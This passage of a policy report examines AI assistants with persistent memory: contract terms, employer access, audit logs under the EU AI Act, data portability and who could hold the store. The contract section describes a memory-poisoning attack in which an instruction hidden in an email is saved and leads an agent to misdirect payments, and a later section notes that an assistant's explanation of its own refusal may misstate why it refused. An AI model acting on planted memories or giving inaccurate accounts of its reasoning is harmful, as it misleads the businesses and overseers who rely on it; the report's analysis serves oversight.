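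The company also has to deal with the notes already stored. Turning the feature off may leave them in place, as it now does in Claude. So the company should first export the American store to see whom the notes are about, then turn the feature off and ask the provider to delete the notes, including any backups in other regions. It may also have to update its privacy notices and its record of transfers for the months in between.

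Pillsbury's company is hypothetical, but providers do set the two locations separately. OpenAI's Sites feature lets staff build small websites in ChatGPT. If a workspace's data must stay in the US or the EU, its new Sites use that region, but existing ones stay where they are. Residency settings for other regions don't apply to Sites (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*), so customers there can't assume that their regional setting covers every new feature.

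Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can demand data that an American company controls, wherever its servers are, so keeping the memory store in Europe wouldn't prevent such a demand.

### What the contract needs to say

The most useful contract change is to broaden the definition of customer data. Many contracts define it as the customer's inputs and the model's outputs, and a note that the system generates and stores for later use is arguably neither. If the definition also includes summaries, embeddings, profiles and anything else the system derives, every other clause that mentions customer data covers the memory store too. A ban on training, for example, would apply to the notes as well as the chats.

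The location clause should name the countries where the provider stores memory and its backups, and where it runs the model. It should also require the provider to give notice before changing any of these locations, early enough for the customer to object. Pillsbury's lawyers warn that a product may have memory even if its standard terms don't mention it.

Deletion needs a deadline for each kind of copy, because a provider can truthfully say it has deleted a chat while keeping the memory drawn from it. OpenAI says it removes an item from search and retrieval as soon as a customer deletes it through the compliance tool, but may keep it internally for up to 30 days. The tool can't delete what OpenAI logs for its own audit or security purposes. Backups can last for weeks or months, according to Illinois ARDC. A certificate that says only "customer data deleted" would prove very little, so the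 contract should require one that lists the original text, the derived notes, the embeddings and the search indexes, and gives the date when the last backup expires.

The contract should specify which of the provider's staff and subcontractors can read the memory, for what reasons, and whether the customer can see a log of that access. Anthropic already does some of this for its most capable models. It records every human review of retained conversations in a log that the reviewers can't change, and eligible organisations can get logs of access to their own data. Other customers can ask to be notified when someone has read their memory, unless the law forbids the notification.

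The contract's definition of an incident should cover more than stolen data. If an attacker hides an instruction in an email and an agent saves it as a memory, no data has leaked, but the agent may send payments to the wrong account for months. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes unlawful alteration, but it covers only personal data, and a supplier's bank details may not qualify. The contract should therefore count two further events as incidents: unauthorised writing to the memory, and one user's notes appearing in another's answers. It should also require the provider to preserve the affected records. Without them, the customer can't work out which later decisions relied on the false memory.

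Large customers can negotiate all this, but most small ones, such as a dental practice that buys ten seats online, must accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. At least until those terms improve, leaving memory off is more realistic for them than demanding a special deletion certificate. They could also choose a product that keeps the memory on the customer's own systems.

### When employer and employee disagree

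Employees may expect more privacy than a work assistant gives them. Its private chat features protect them from a colleague looking at their screen, but not from their employer. ChatGPT's locked chats need a PIN or device authentication to open, but they still appear in the employer's compliance logs. Claude's incognito chats don't show up in an employee's own history, but the organisation's owners can export them. Copilot's temporary chats are as visible to administrators as any others.

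While an organisation has Claude's memory switched off, its members can't view or delete their entries in the settings, but the entries still appear in the employer's exports. An employee who once told Claude about her divorce could then be unable to delete that entry, even though her employer could read it. Under the GDPR, she can ask her employer for a copy or for erasure. It would be much better if members could still delete their entries while memory was off.

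Old personal memories can also move into the workplace. Someone who accepts an invitation to a ChatGPT Business workspace can merge their personal account into it. Their memories move with their chats, and they can't undo the merger. In Enterprise workspaces with a verified domain, some users must migrate or deactivate their personal workspace within seven days, and they can't use the company workspace until they do. OpenAI suggests exporting conversations first. Deactivation is probably better than migration for anyone who has discussed their health or a job search in that account.

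Employers may have legitimate reasons to inspect this memory, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit, answering a client who wants a note corrected or investigating a leak. In Europe, they also have to respect their employees' private lives. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages to his fiancée and brother on an account he had opened for work. The employer had told him not to use company equipment for personal purposes, but the European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. They should have asked whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring, how far it went and whether something less intrusive would have been enough.

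The same questions apply to memory, and the second is harder to answer. An employer that searches chats for a client's name will mostly see conversations about that client, whereas opening an employee's memory summary shows a description of the employee. AEPD lists the profiling of an agent's users as a threat that authorised use can create, and suggests pseudonymising users as one safeguard. An employer could follow that advice by searching the memory for a specific matter without opening the rest of the profile.

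In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to let a works council block ChatGPT, partly because employees used private accounts and the employer couldn't see their data. An employer that can export data from its workspace can't rely on that reasoning, and would probably have to agree with the council who may read the memory and when.

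Sometimes the employer has too little control. If a client asks a firm to erase an incorrect note about him, the firm, as controller, has to deal with the request. But the owner of a Claude workspace may find the note in an export and be unable to edit it, and then has to ask the employee or Anthropic to delete it. If the employee has left or refuses, the firm cannot meet its legal duty without Anthropic's help.

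When an employee leaves, she and her employer can also disagree over who keeps the useful part of the memory. An account manager's AI assistant may have learned over two years which clients dislike phone calls and which always ask for a discount. The employer paid for that knowledge and will want it for her successor, but memories in ChatGPT Business can't move to another user. Claude has an experimental feature that lets people export their memory for use elsewhere. If her plan includes it, she could take her clients' habits to a competitor along with her own preference for short emails. The employer's confidentiality rules would still apply to the client information but hardly to her email preference, and somebody would have to go through the notes to separate them.

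## What must a deployer be told to oversee an AI system that remembers?

A company can learn from an audit what its provider stores and whether deleted notes really disappear, but not how the stored notes affect its own decisions. When an assistant with memory gives a bad answer, somebody has to find out whether a note caused it, where the note came from and what else it has influenced.

### Why tests before launch stop applying

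An assistant without memory starts every session in the same state, so last month's test results should still roughly hold if the model, its instructions and its documents haven't changed. Ding and colleagues describe how memory breaks this assumption. A stored preference can silently fill in the settings of a tool call, and an old summary can override fresh evidence because the system retrieves it more readily. Filtering what the user types doesn't help, because the problem is already in the stored memory.

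The earlier notation can express this. Let $\mathcal{M}_t$ be the store at time $t$. The chance of a wrong answer to a question $q$ is then:

$$e(q, \mathcal{M}_t) = \Pr(y \text{ is wrong} \mid [\mathcal{M}_t \parallel q])$$

A test before launch usually measures $e(q, \varnothing)$, the error rate with an empty store. Employees later get $e(q, \mathcal{M}_t)$, which can be much higher or lower. The store also changes with use:

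$$\mathcal{M}_{t+1} = g(\mathcal{M}_t, q_t, y_t)$$

Here $g$ stands for whatever process writes, revises and deletes notes. It can use the assistant's answer $y_t$ as well as the user's question, so a wrong answer may be saved as a note that leads to more wrong answers later.

Nobody can test an AI system with every possible set of stored notes. Thirty-two notes, about the average in Dash and colleagues' sample, can be present or absent in $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) combinations. Most notes have nothing to do with a given question, but a tester who tries only the few that seem likely to matter may miss others that do. In PersistBench, notes about education often distorted answers about health, a combination few testers would have thought to try.

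A provider's benchmark scores don't solve the problem either. Many memory benchmarks use questions about old conversations, which test whether the system can recall a fact but not whether it should still act on that fact. Ding and colleagues found no widely used benchmark that combines real actions, a privacy limit and recovery from a bad memory.

The Council of Europe's May draft recommends continuous evaluation because a language model can give many different outputs for one input. An August revision adds that organisations should test the complete deployed system before launch and after any significant change, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. For an assistant with memory, a complete test would need a memory store that contains some old and contradictory notes. A "significant change" is harder to define when the store changes every day. A company could ask the same few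 questions every week from real staff accounts and compare the replies with answers it knows to be right.

### A refund refused

Suppose a chain of outdoor shops gives its staff an assistant whose memory the provider hosts. During a January sale, an employee tells the assistant that customers can return sale items only within 30 days. A background process turns this into the note "The refund window is 30 days." The sale ends, and nobody looks at the note again.

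In October, a customer brings back a full-price tent after 40 days. The chain's policy, which the assistant can access, allows 60 days for full-price goods. The same employee asks the assistant whether she can give a refund. It says no, and she turns the customer away.

The customer complains. A manager at head office types the same question into his own account and gets the right answer. He used the same model, the same policy document and the same words, so he may well conclude that the employee misread the reply. To find out what happened, the chain needs much more than the question and the answer:

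| What the chain needs | What it would learn | Closest thing providers now offer |
|---|---|---|
| Memories retrieved for the answer | The 30-day note was in the prompt | ChatGPT's list of sources, which may be incomplete |
| Their wording at that moment | The note didn't mention sale items | Earlier versions of notes in some ChatGPT accounts; Gemini's history of changes |
| Source | The note came from a chat about the sale | ChatGPT's links to the chat, file or email |
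| Process that wrote it | A background process dropped the condition | Rarely shown |
| Date | The note dates from January | Traces of each saved memory in older ChatGPT exports |
| Permissions when written | The employee had no power to set refund policy | Rarely shown |
| Later edits | Nobody has changed the note since | Missing from the audit logs of Copilot and Claude Enterprise |
| Actions that relied on it | Other customers may have been refused too | Rarely shown |

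Several of these tools are for individual users. The employee could perhaps open the sources under her own reply, but that doesn't give head office a record it can search after she has left.

The source of a note matters even when its wording is clear. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Kwon in which a memory kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source. This was worse than having no memory, because the system was confident of the conclusion and couldn't correct it. The solution was to save the source first. A recorded source also helps when somebody has tampered with the memory, because it can show that a note came from outside the company.

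Permissions are easy to overlook. If the employee tells the assistant she prefers short answers, it should remember that. If she mentions a refund rule, her remark shouldn't outrank the chain's written policy. If the memory store keeps both remarks as plain sentences, the model has to infer which one has authority. Permissions can also expire, as when a temporary manager's appointment ends, so the record has to show which permissions applied when the note was written and which apply today.

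Even a perfect retrieval record shows only that the note was in the prompt. The chain could test whether the note caused the refusal by rerunning the question with and without it on the same model version. One run of each isn't enough, because the model samples its answers. If the assistant refused the refund in 17 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it, the note almost certainly caused the refusal. The chain can run this test only if it has the exact wording of the prompt and the provider still offers the old model.

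Asking the assistant why it refused would be quicker but less reliable. According to PPC Land, the August draft says that the text a model writes while reasoning "should not be regarded as a reliable audit record". The assistant might say that it had followed company policy, which is how a helpful assistant would normally explain a refusal.

### What the providers' documents reveal

In their June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues also read the public documentation for several products, including ChatGPT and Claude Code. They noted what each product stores and what users or administrators can do about it, then compared this with their list of what a governed record needs.

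The paper found that the products already give users and organisations some control over memory. Claude Code makes it fairly easy to see where a memory applies, because the location of each memory file shows whether it belongs to a user, a project or the organisation.

However, the documents rarely described how to see where a derived memory came from or what permissions applied when the system wrote it. They also rarely described how to undo an outside action that a memory had influenced. In the refund case, the chain could probably delete the 30-day note but might be unable to explain it or find the other customers it had affected.

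Ding and colleagues could assess only the documents, so their finding doesn't rule out that a provider keeps a full history internally and uses it to investigate faults. Some products have also changed since June. An internal record doesn't help the shop chain unless the provider agrees to share it, and the chain can't ask for a specific record if it doesn't know what the provider keeps.

The difficulty doesn't seem to be technical. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of storing memory and concludes that stores outside the model best support provenance, permissions and deletion logs, while model weights support them least. A provider could therefore attach a source and a date to each note it hosts.

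A small trial by Ding and colleagues suggests what happens when a store keeps only text. They tested seven systems in nine scenarios, such as a permission that changes after a restart or two people who give conflicting instructions. They checked whether each system met 15 positive duties, such as recording a deletion or reporting a conflict, and ran another 41 checks for errors, such as revealing a deleted value.

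| System | Duties met, out of 15 | Errors avoided, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the rules directly | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Each of three stores of raw text | 7 | 40 |
| Imitation of Mem0 that extracts facts | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself | 3 | 36 |

The two scores have to be separate because the system with no memory never revealed a deleted value, having never kept one. The model could work out from the text whether someone had deleted a value. The three text stores scored the same, even though they gave the model anything from the most recent events to the whole history, which suggests that they lacked the right kind of record. Turning events into short facts, as many memory products do, made the results worse.

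The researchers wrote both the rules being tested and the reference program, which they designed to follow those rules. The five systems with ungoverned memory used a small language model on a local computer, so the scores are weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude would do. A larger model might well do better if it got the right information from the memory store.

### Undoing what the note did

Once the chain finds the incorrect 30-day note, deleting it is safer than only telling the assistant that the window is 60 days. The correction could leave both notes in memory. In research that Ding and colleagues describe, agents often recalled a user's earlier correction but still went against it most of the time.

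Other notes may depend on the deleted one. The assistant might also have saved "After a month, send customers to the manufacturer", which would remain after the deletion. In a benchmark by Jung and colleagues, also covered in the survey, current systems scored only 3% on updating the entries affected by a change. The chain should therefore search for related notes, then ask the original question again.

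The customers who were refused refunds are a separate problem. Suppose the employee asked the assistant 300 refund questions between January and October. If a record shows that the assistant retrieved the note for 45 of them and advised against a refund in 12 of those, staff can review the 12 cases in a morning. Without that record, they have to read all 300 chats, if the chats still exist, and guess which answers the note affected.

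If an agent pays refunds itself, restoring its earlier state can do further damage. Ding and colleagues explain that a restored agent may write a slightly different request from the one it sent before. The payment system then treats it as new and pays the customer twice. To avoid this, the agent needs a lasting record, kept outside its own memory, of what it has already done. Some effects can only be corrected with a new action, such as paying a customer who should have been paid in October.

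Little research covers how to recover after a memory has gone wrong. In Ding and colleagues' survey, none of the works from before 2025 offered a way to roll back decisions, and under 10% of those from 2026 did. They found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires. A customer who asks a provider for these figures is unlikely to get a good answer yet.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

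The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and let the deployer monitor how the system operates.

Article 12 doesn't specify whether the system must log each time it retrieves a memory. It lists specific events only for certain biometric systems. In the refund case, the manager had both the questions and the answers and still couldn't see why the answers differed, though a provider could argue that logging these is enough. If stored notes change the answers, a log that leaves them out hardly allows a deployer to monitor the system. Logging the complete prompt, including any notes the software inserted, would at least record what the model received.

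Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The article doesn't mention memory, but instructions for an assistant that remembers would be incomplete if they didn't explain what it saves, when it revises its notes, how to switch memory off and whether the provider's accuracy figures come from tests with an empty memory.

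The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The deployer must also monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, so if they don't cover memory, it has little guidance on how to monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

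Deployers need more than an organisation chart to prove that someone is overseeing the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says the evidence should include a named reviewer, the decisions that person can make, what triggers an intervention and where to escalate a problem. For memory, the reviewer would also need access to the notes and permission to delete them. A shop manager who has to ask the provider to remove a wrong refund rule has little power to carry out the oversight they are responsible for.

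These duties probably wouldn't apply to the refund assistant, because refunds aren't among the high-risk areas. Those areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The GDPR may not help much either, because a general refund rule is barely personal data, if at all. The customer can see or correct the chain's record of her refusal, but that gives the chain no right to the note's history, which it has to get through its contract.

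The position would change if the chain used the assistant's notes to assess its employees' performance, since employment is a high-risk area. Under Article 25, a company can take on a provider's legal duties if it changes the intended purpose of a general assistant so that the assistant becomes high-risk. The chain would then have to ensure that the system met Articles 12 and 13, even though another company runs the memory store.

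### The new dates

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Articles 12, 13 and 26 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both dates for deployers, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the sections of the Act containing the three articles.

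The change came in an amending law published in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is separate from the proposed GDPR changes still under negotiation. The reasons it gives include late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies and procedures to check compliance. Waiting for the standards was reasonable, because providers would otherwise have had to guess how to meet some of the requirements. But companies are already using assistants that remember, and notes written now could still affect answers in December 2027.

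### Logs under whose control?

Deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatically generated logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can set a different period.

The limit is reasonable, since a dental practice can't preserve files on a server it can't access. But when the provider hosts the memory, the limit may exclude the most useful logs. The provider's software chooses which notes to put into the prompt, so the record of that step may exist only on the provider's servers. The deployer may keep every question and answer, and comply with Article 26, without being able to explain any of the answers.

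Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists a matching duty for the provider to keep the logs that are under its control. Authorities can ask the provider for access to these logs under Article 21. The Act doesn't give deployers an equally explicit right to demand them. A deployer could argue that it has such a right in effect, because Article 12 requires the logs to support its monitoring and Article 13 requires instructions on collecting them. That argument seems good against a provider that shares nothing, but it is weaker against one that shares chats and leaves out retrieved notes.

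It is also unclear when a deployer controls a log. If a provider makes logs available to download for 30 days, as OpenAI does with its compliance logs, the customer arguably controls them during that time. A deployer of a high-risk system should download them regularly or agree on a longer period with the provider, rather than let them expire and then claim that it never controlled them.

The wording could also encourage companies to choose products with no exportable logs, since they would have fewer records to keep than with a more open product. Buyers can avoid this by making access to retrieval logs a condition of purchase, alongside the audit rights in the contract.

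### An inventory of memory stores

Before a company can ask for the right logs, it needs to know which memories exist. The Council of Europe's August draft recommends that organisations using agents keep a documented inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow. Without one, the shop chain might check the employee's saved memories and find nothing, because the 30-day note is in the memory of a project called "January sale".

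For each store, the inventory should give the host, the people and processes that can write to it, the retention period and the way to export its contents. The chain would list saved memories, summaries, project memories, search indexes of its policy documents and the logs. The chain would have to update the list whenever the provider adds a feature, and most inventories would probably fail at this step.

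The draft doesn't require this, but a company could make a first version of the inventory in a few days, and much of the information would also be useful for GDPR impact assessments.

### How much to record

Full records would make the refund easy to investigate, but they would also create another large store of information about people. If 200 employees each ask 50 questions a day and the assistant retrieves ten notes per question, it makes 100,000 retrievals a day. At 200 bytes each, the records of those retrievals would take up only about 20 megabytes a day, so storage costs are no reason to keep fewer of them.

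Privacy is a better reason. The log would show what each employee asked, when, and perhaps who needed help with simple tasks. A manager could use it to rank staff, although the company had said it was for investigating errors. The AEPD had this surveillance risk in mind when it called such logs "shadow memory". The log would also include customers, some of whom had never heard of the assistant.

The Council of Europe's August draft calls for records that are detailed enough to reconstruct a sequence of actions but also proportionate, with their own access controls and retention limits. It leaves the organisation to decide what is proportionate. A sensible approach is to record more where a mistake would matter more. An assistant that refuses refunds or screens job applicants needs a detailed record of the notes it used, while one that suggests newsletter titles may need almost none.

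A company can also separate the history of a decision from the text of the notes behind it. For each note, the main log would record only its number, version and date, the process that wrote it and the action that followed. The text would be stored separately, where fewer people could read it, and kept for a shorter time. An investigator could then look up the notes behind one disputed refund without reading everything the employee had discussed that week.

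Erasure is the hardest case. Some researchers have proposed logs that nobody can alter, which are excellent evidence of what happened. But Ding and colleagues point out that deleting an entry on request would break the rule against altering the log. If a company erases a note about a customer's illness at her request, but the log still contains the note's full text, the company still holds the information.

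With the text stored separately, the company could delete it and keep only an entry recording that note 4,812 influenced a decision on October 9 and that someone later erased the note. Even this entry may be personal data if it can be traced to the customer, so it also needs a deletion date. The company could no longer rerun the decision with the original wording, which is usually acceptable for a refund once the deadline for complaints has passed. If the note had helped to reject a job applicant, the company might need the text for longer to defend itself against a discrimination claim, and the applicant might need it to prove one.

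## Could someone other than the provider hold the memory?

Many of the problems described so far arise because one company runs both the model and the memory store. Users can already move their memories to a rival provider, but that provider then runs both. Keeping the store outside any provider is harder, and most ways of doing it still send some of the memories to a provider with each question.

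### Moving memory to another assistant

Someone leaving ChatGPT may want to take both their old chats and the memory ChatGPT has made from them. The chats are easier to move. Most major assistants let users download their chats, and Google and Meta accept chat files from other companies (Tech and Social Cohesion, *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, 2026). Gemini users can import up to five zip files a day, each up to 5 GB, and then continue their old conversations there (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*).

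Users can move memory between assistants by copy and paste. Gemini and Claude each supply a prompt for the user to paste into the old assistant, and the user then copies the reply into the new one. Claude's prompt is a request for every stored memory and anything learned from past chats, in the user's own words where possible, and for confirmation that the list is complete. Claude turns the reply into separate entries. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

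This method depends on the old assistant describing its own memory correctly, and Joshi and Ellis both found such descriptions unreliable. ChatGPT's official data export isn't a good substitute. It can take up to seven days to arrive and doesn't contain the memory as a clean, transferable file, according to TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude*.

Even a complete list of memories omits the conversations they came from. Suppose the user with the wrong ibuprofen note moves to Claude and allows it to save sensitive topics. Claude receives the line "The user can't take ibuprofen", perhaps with a date, but not the chat about the father, so the mistake is harder to discover. The original note also remains in ChatGPT, so the user has to correct it at both companies. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, makes a similar point about Google's launch demo, in which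 the pasted text describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of someone's memories. He argues that such a text records a system's interpretation of what the person meant more than what they said.

The imported material also comes under the new company's terms. Google uses imported chats to train its models, so chats that a user had kept out of OpenAI's training could end up in Google's.

Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting the import tools on November 19. But Google's help page excludes work and school accounts, as well as users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* contradicts this by announcing the tools for UK users. The exclusions affect many of the people with the strongest legal right to move their data.

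The Center for Democracy and Technology built Selective Memory, a tool for people who want to move only some of their chats. It reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own device and flags conversations about topics such as health or money. The user chooses what to keep, and the tool produces a cleaned file. It uses keywords and simple patterns, so it should catch "epilepsy" but could miss a chat about no longer being allowed to drive. Users also have to install Python, a programming language. Tech and Social Cohesion adds that a readable archive on a phone could be dangerous at a checkpoint for someone in a conflict zone.

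### What Article 20 leaves behind

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people receive the personal data they have "provided to a controller" in a structured, machine-readable format, and have it sent directly to another company where this is technically feasible. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, "provided" data includes what a service observes, such as a search history or a heart rate, as well as what the person types, but not what the company infers, such as a credit score or a user profile.

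A ChatGPT user can therefore take their own messages with them. They can probably also take a saved memory that repeats a message, since rewording a fact doesn't turn it into an inference. But the right doesn't cover conclusions in the memory summary, such as that the user worries about money or learns best from examples, and these may be the most useful to a new assistant.

The right also applies only when the company relies on consent or a contract to process the data, as the ICO's *Your right to data portability* explains. If a provider relies on legitimate interests for the notes it makes automatically, Article 20 doesn't cover those notes, even the accurate paraphrases. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory in the EU, so Gemini's users there have a better claim.

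One reason to leave out inferences is that the company did the analysis, and a rival shouldn't get the results for nothing. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a non-profit that works with technology companies on moving data between services, also wants portability rules to focus on content that users created (*Digging in on personal AI portability*, 2024). Leaving out inferences makes sense for a credit score, which could reveal how a bank assesses risk, but less sense for a note that someone likes short explanations.

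In practice, users may lose more time than information because of this gap. The right of access in Article 15 covers inferences, although the copy needn't be in a format that software can process easily. The format matters less when a language model reads the copy. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) suggests that AI services may be able to import data in almost any format, without first agreeing on a shared one. A user could request the inferences, wait up to a month, and paste them into the new assistant. The new assistant could also draw its own conclusions from the old chats, if the user still has them.

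Direct transfers between companies remain rare. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) says it is hard to imagine that technical feasibility is still a plausible barrier. Borem and Dusseault, in *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, partly blame a lack of trust between services. Before OpenAI sends two years of someone's memories to a small start-up, it needs some assurance that the user requested the transfer and that the start-up will protect the memories. DTI vets recipients for this purpose through a registry, and its *AI & Data Portability* describes a common format for chat histories.

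### Switching under the Data Act

Business customers may have a stronger right to the derived notes under the EU's Data Act, whose rules on leaving a cloud service have applied since September 2025. The Act covers software that customers use over the cloud, so an enterprise workspace with memory probably qualifies. The provider can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days. It must then keep the data available for at least another 30 days before erasing it. From January 12, 2027, the provider can't charge for the switch.

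The Act lets customers export inputs, outputs and metadata that their use of the service has "directly or indirectly generated", except for the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. An assistant's notes about a law firm's clients fit that description well. The firm could therefore have a better claim to move an inference about a client than the client has under Article 20. No court appears to have tested this reading. The plain text of a note reveals very little about how the provider's memory process works, though a provider might object that it does.

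Embeddings are less useful to export than the text itself. Different embedding models assign different coordinates to the same sentence, so the new provider would normally compute its own embeddings from the text.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further, but only for services that the European Commission has designated. The companies that run these services, called gatekeepers, must give users free, continuous access to the data that users provide or generate through their activity. For example, people can now transfer their Facebook posts, Google searches and Amazon purchases, and around 40 outside developers use the connections that allow this, according to the European Commission's *DMA Review*. A similar connection for memory could keep two assistants up to date, whereas current import tools copy only what the old assistant held at the time of the import.

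The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists 23 services from seven companies as designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) as of April. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the companies. Google's parent company is, but Gemini is not one of the listed services. The DMA can apply to virtual assistants, but the Commission had not designated any. As ICLE, a US think tank, points out, a standalone AI service is outside the Act unless it fits an existing category.

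Some groups want the Commission to designate chatbots under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The Commission decided against revising the DMA, but said it would assess whether certain AI services count as virtual assistants. To meet the DMA's definition, a virtual assistant must respond to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. A chatbot that only answers questions might fall outside that definition, but one that reads a user's Gmail and books a table would fit it well.

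OpenAI would probably be large enough for the DMA to apply. One of the DMA's thresholds is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). In August, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments and independent audits but doesn't give users a right to move their memory.

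### What the provider sees without holding the store

All of these rules help people move between providers. The alternative is to store the memory elsewhere and give the provider only what it needs for each answer.

Suppose a user's notes $\mathcal{M}_u$ are in a place the provider can't reach. For question number $t$, some software picks a few relevant notes, $r_t$, and sends them along with the question $q_t$:

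$$p_t = [r_t \parallel q_t]$$

The provider's computers still receive $r_t$ as readable text. After $T$ questions, the provider has received this part of the store:

$$S_T = r_1 \cup r_2 \cup \dots \cup r_T$$

If the store contains 100 notes and the software sends five with each question, with every note equally likely, the provider will on average have seen a share of $1 - 0.95^T$ of the notes after $T$ questions. That is 64% after 20 questions and 92% after 50. In real use, some notes would come up constantly and others never, so the share would grow more slowly. Still, a provider that keeps the prompts it receives could reconstruct much of a store it never held, so how long it keeps them matters about as much as where the store is.

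### On the user's device

A user can keep notes in files on a laptop or in a personal data store, which is an online account that the user controls and can open to chosen apps. The ICO's *Right to data portability* mentions such stores as one place to put exported data.

Something still has to write the notes and choose between them. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on personal memory, says that most memory systems now send this work to a provider's model. The provider may then receive whole conversations to summarise, even though the finished notes stay on the laptop. A small model on the laptop could do the work instead, and the provider would see only $r_t$ and the question. If the model that answers also runs on the laptop, no outside company sees anything, but the answers will usually be worse than those of the leading models.

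Keeping files on one's own computer doesn't make them safe. DTI describes people giving OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to all their local files and login details, which it calls "a wildly insecure path". The company Fabric takes a more cautious approach with a tool that converts a downloaded ChatGPT archive into context for such an agent, so the agent doesn't need access to the ChatGPT account.

The father who can't take ibuprofen would be worse off under this arrangement. If his child keeps the note on a laptop for private use, the GDPR's household exemption applies and no company holds the memory. He could still ask the provider about any prompts it has kept, but nobody would have a duty to show him the note or correct it.

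### With the deployer

An organisation can run the memory store on its own systems and let the model query it, as Claude's memory tool allows. If a lawyer asks an assistant to draft a letter to a client, the model sends a search request to the firm's server. The server checks that the lawyer works for that client and returns three notes. The provider sees the request, those notes and the draft, but not the firm's notes about other clients.

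The firm could also replace names with codes before the notes leave its server, then put the names back into the draft. This hides a client's identity in a routine tenancy dispute, but probably not in a case that has been in the newspapers.

Holding the memory itself would also have helped the shop chain that wrongly refused a refund, because its own server could have recorded which notes it sent for each answer. The chain could also switch to another company's model without moving the memory. But it would have to secure the server, back it up and fix retrieval failures, which a dental practice with ten seats is unlikely to do well. Employees may also prefer that the provider hold the memory, since their employer has more reason to read what an assistant has noted about them.

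### With an independent custodian

A third possibility is for a company or non-profit that doesn't sell AI models to hold the memory and owe legal duties to the user. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a related idea, that companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer. Critics replied that a company whose profits depend on using the data can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. That objection is weaker when the custodian's only business is keeping the data safe.

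EU law already has something similar in the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. Under the Act, a data intermediary can't use the data it handles for its own purposes, and if it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests. A service that passed one person's memories to several assistants could probably qualify as an intermediary. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make this regime voluntary.

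The provider would see only the notes that the custodian released. The custodian would see all of them unless the user held the encryption key, and then the user's own device would have to search them. If the user didn't hold the key, two companies would know about the user's epilepsy instead of one. But the user would have a record of every note and release, and the provider couldn't alter it.

It isn't clear who would pay for this. People who get memory free with ChatGPT may not want to pay a second company to look after it, and a custodian that depended on fees from OpenAI would hardly be independent.

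| Who holds the store | What the model's provider receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Everything | The user depends on one company |
| User, with an outside model | Notes sent with each question, and whole chats if its model writes the notes | Loss, theft and poor upkeep |
| User, with a local model | Nothing | Weaker answers |
| Deployer | Search requests and the notes returned | Cost, and the employer's access to notes about staff |
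| Independent custodian | Notes the custodian releases | A second company may see everything |

### The Stanford proposal

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) held its workshop in March 2026 with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The workshop report proposes that each person have a single memory that they govern and that many different assistants can query. Ideally, the software that manages it would run on the person's device or somewhere else they control.

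The design has five parts. The store holds readable entries, each with a date, source, category and level of confidence. A permission service checks which categories an app may see and for how long, and a router then picks the least information the task needs. A log records who read or changed each entry. A common interface lets different assistants add, search, update and delete entries. The design also keeps what users said separate from what a model inferred, and lets users see and correct the inferences.

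In the report's example, a pupil called Alice switches maths apps. She gives the new app access only to her maths results and learning preferences, and it can start at her level on the first day.

Earlier attempts at user-held data had similar aims. The report discusses Solid-style pods, personal stores whose owners can grant and withdraw access. Pods did give people control, but hosting one was a nuisance, few apps supported them, and users could do little to set permissions in ordinary language. The report names three problems that recur across such projects:

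- People won't keep adding data by hand.
- Old entries go stale unless something updates them.
- Each service needs enough information to be useful without getting too much.

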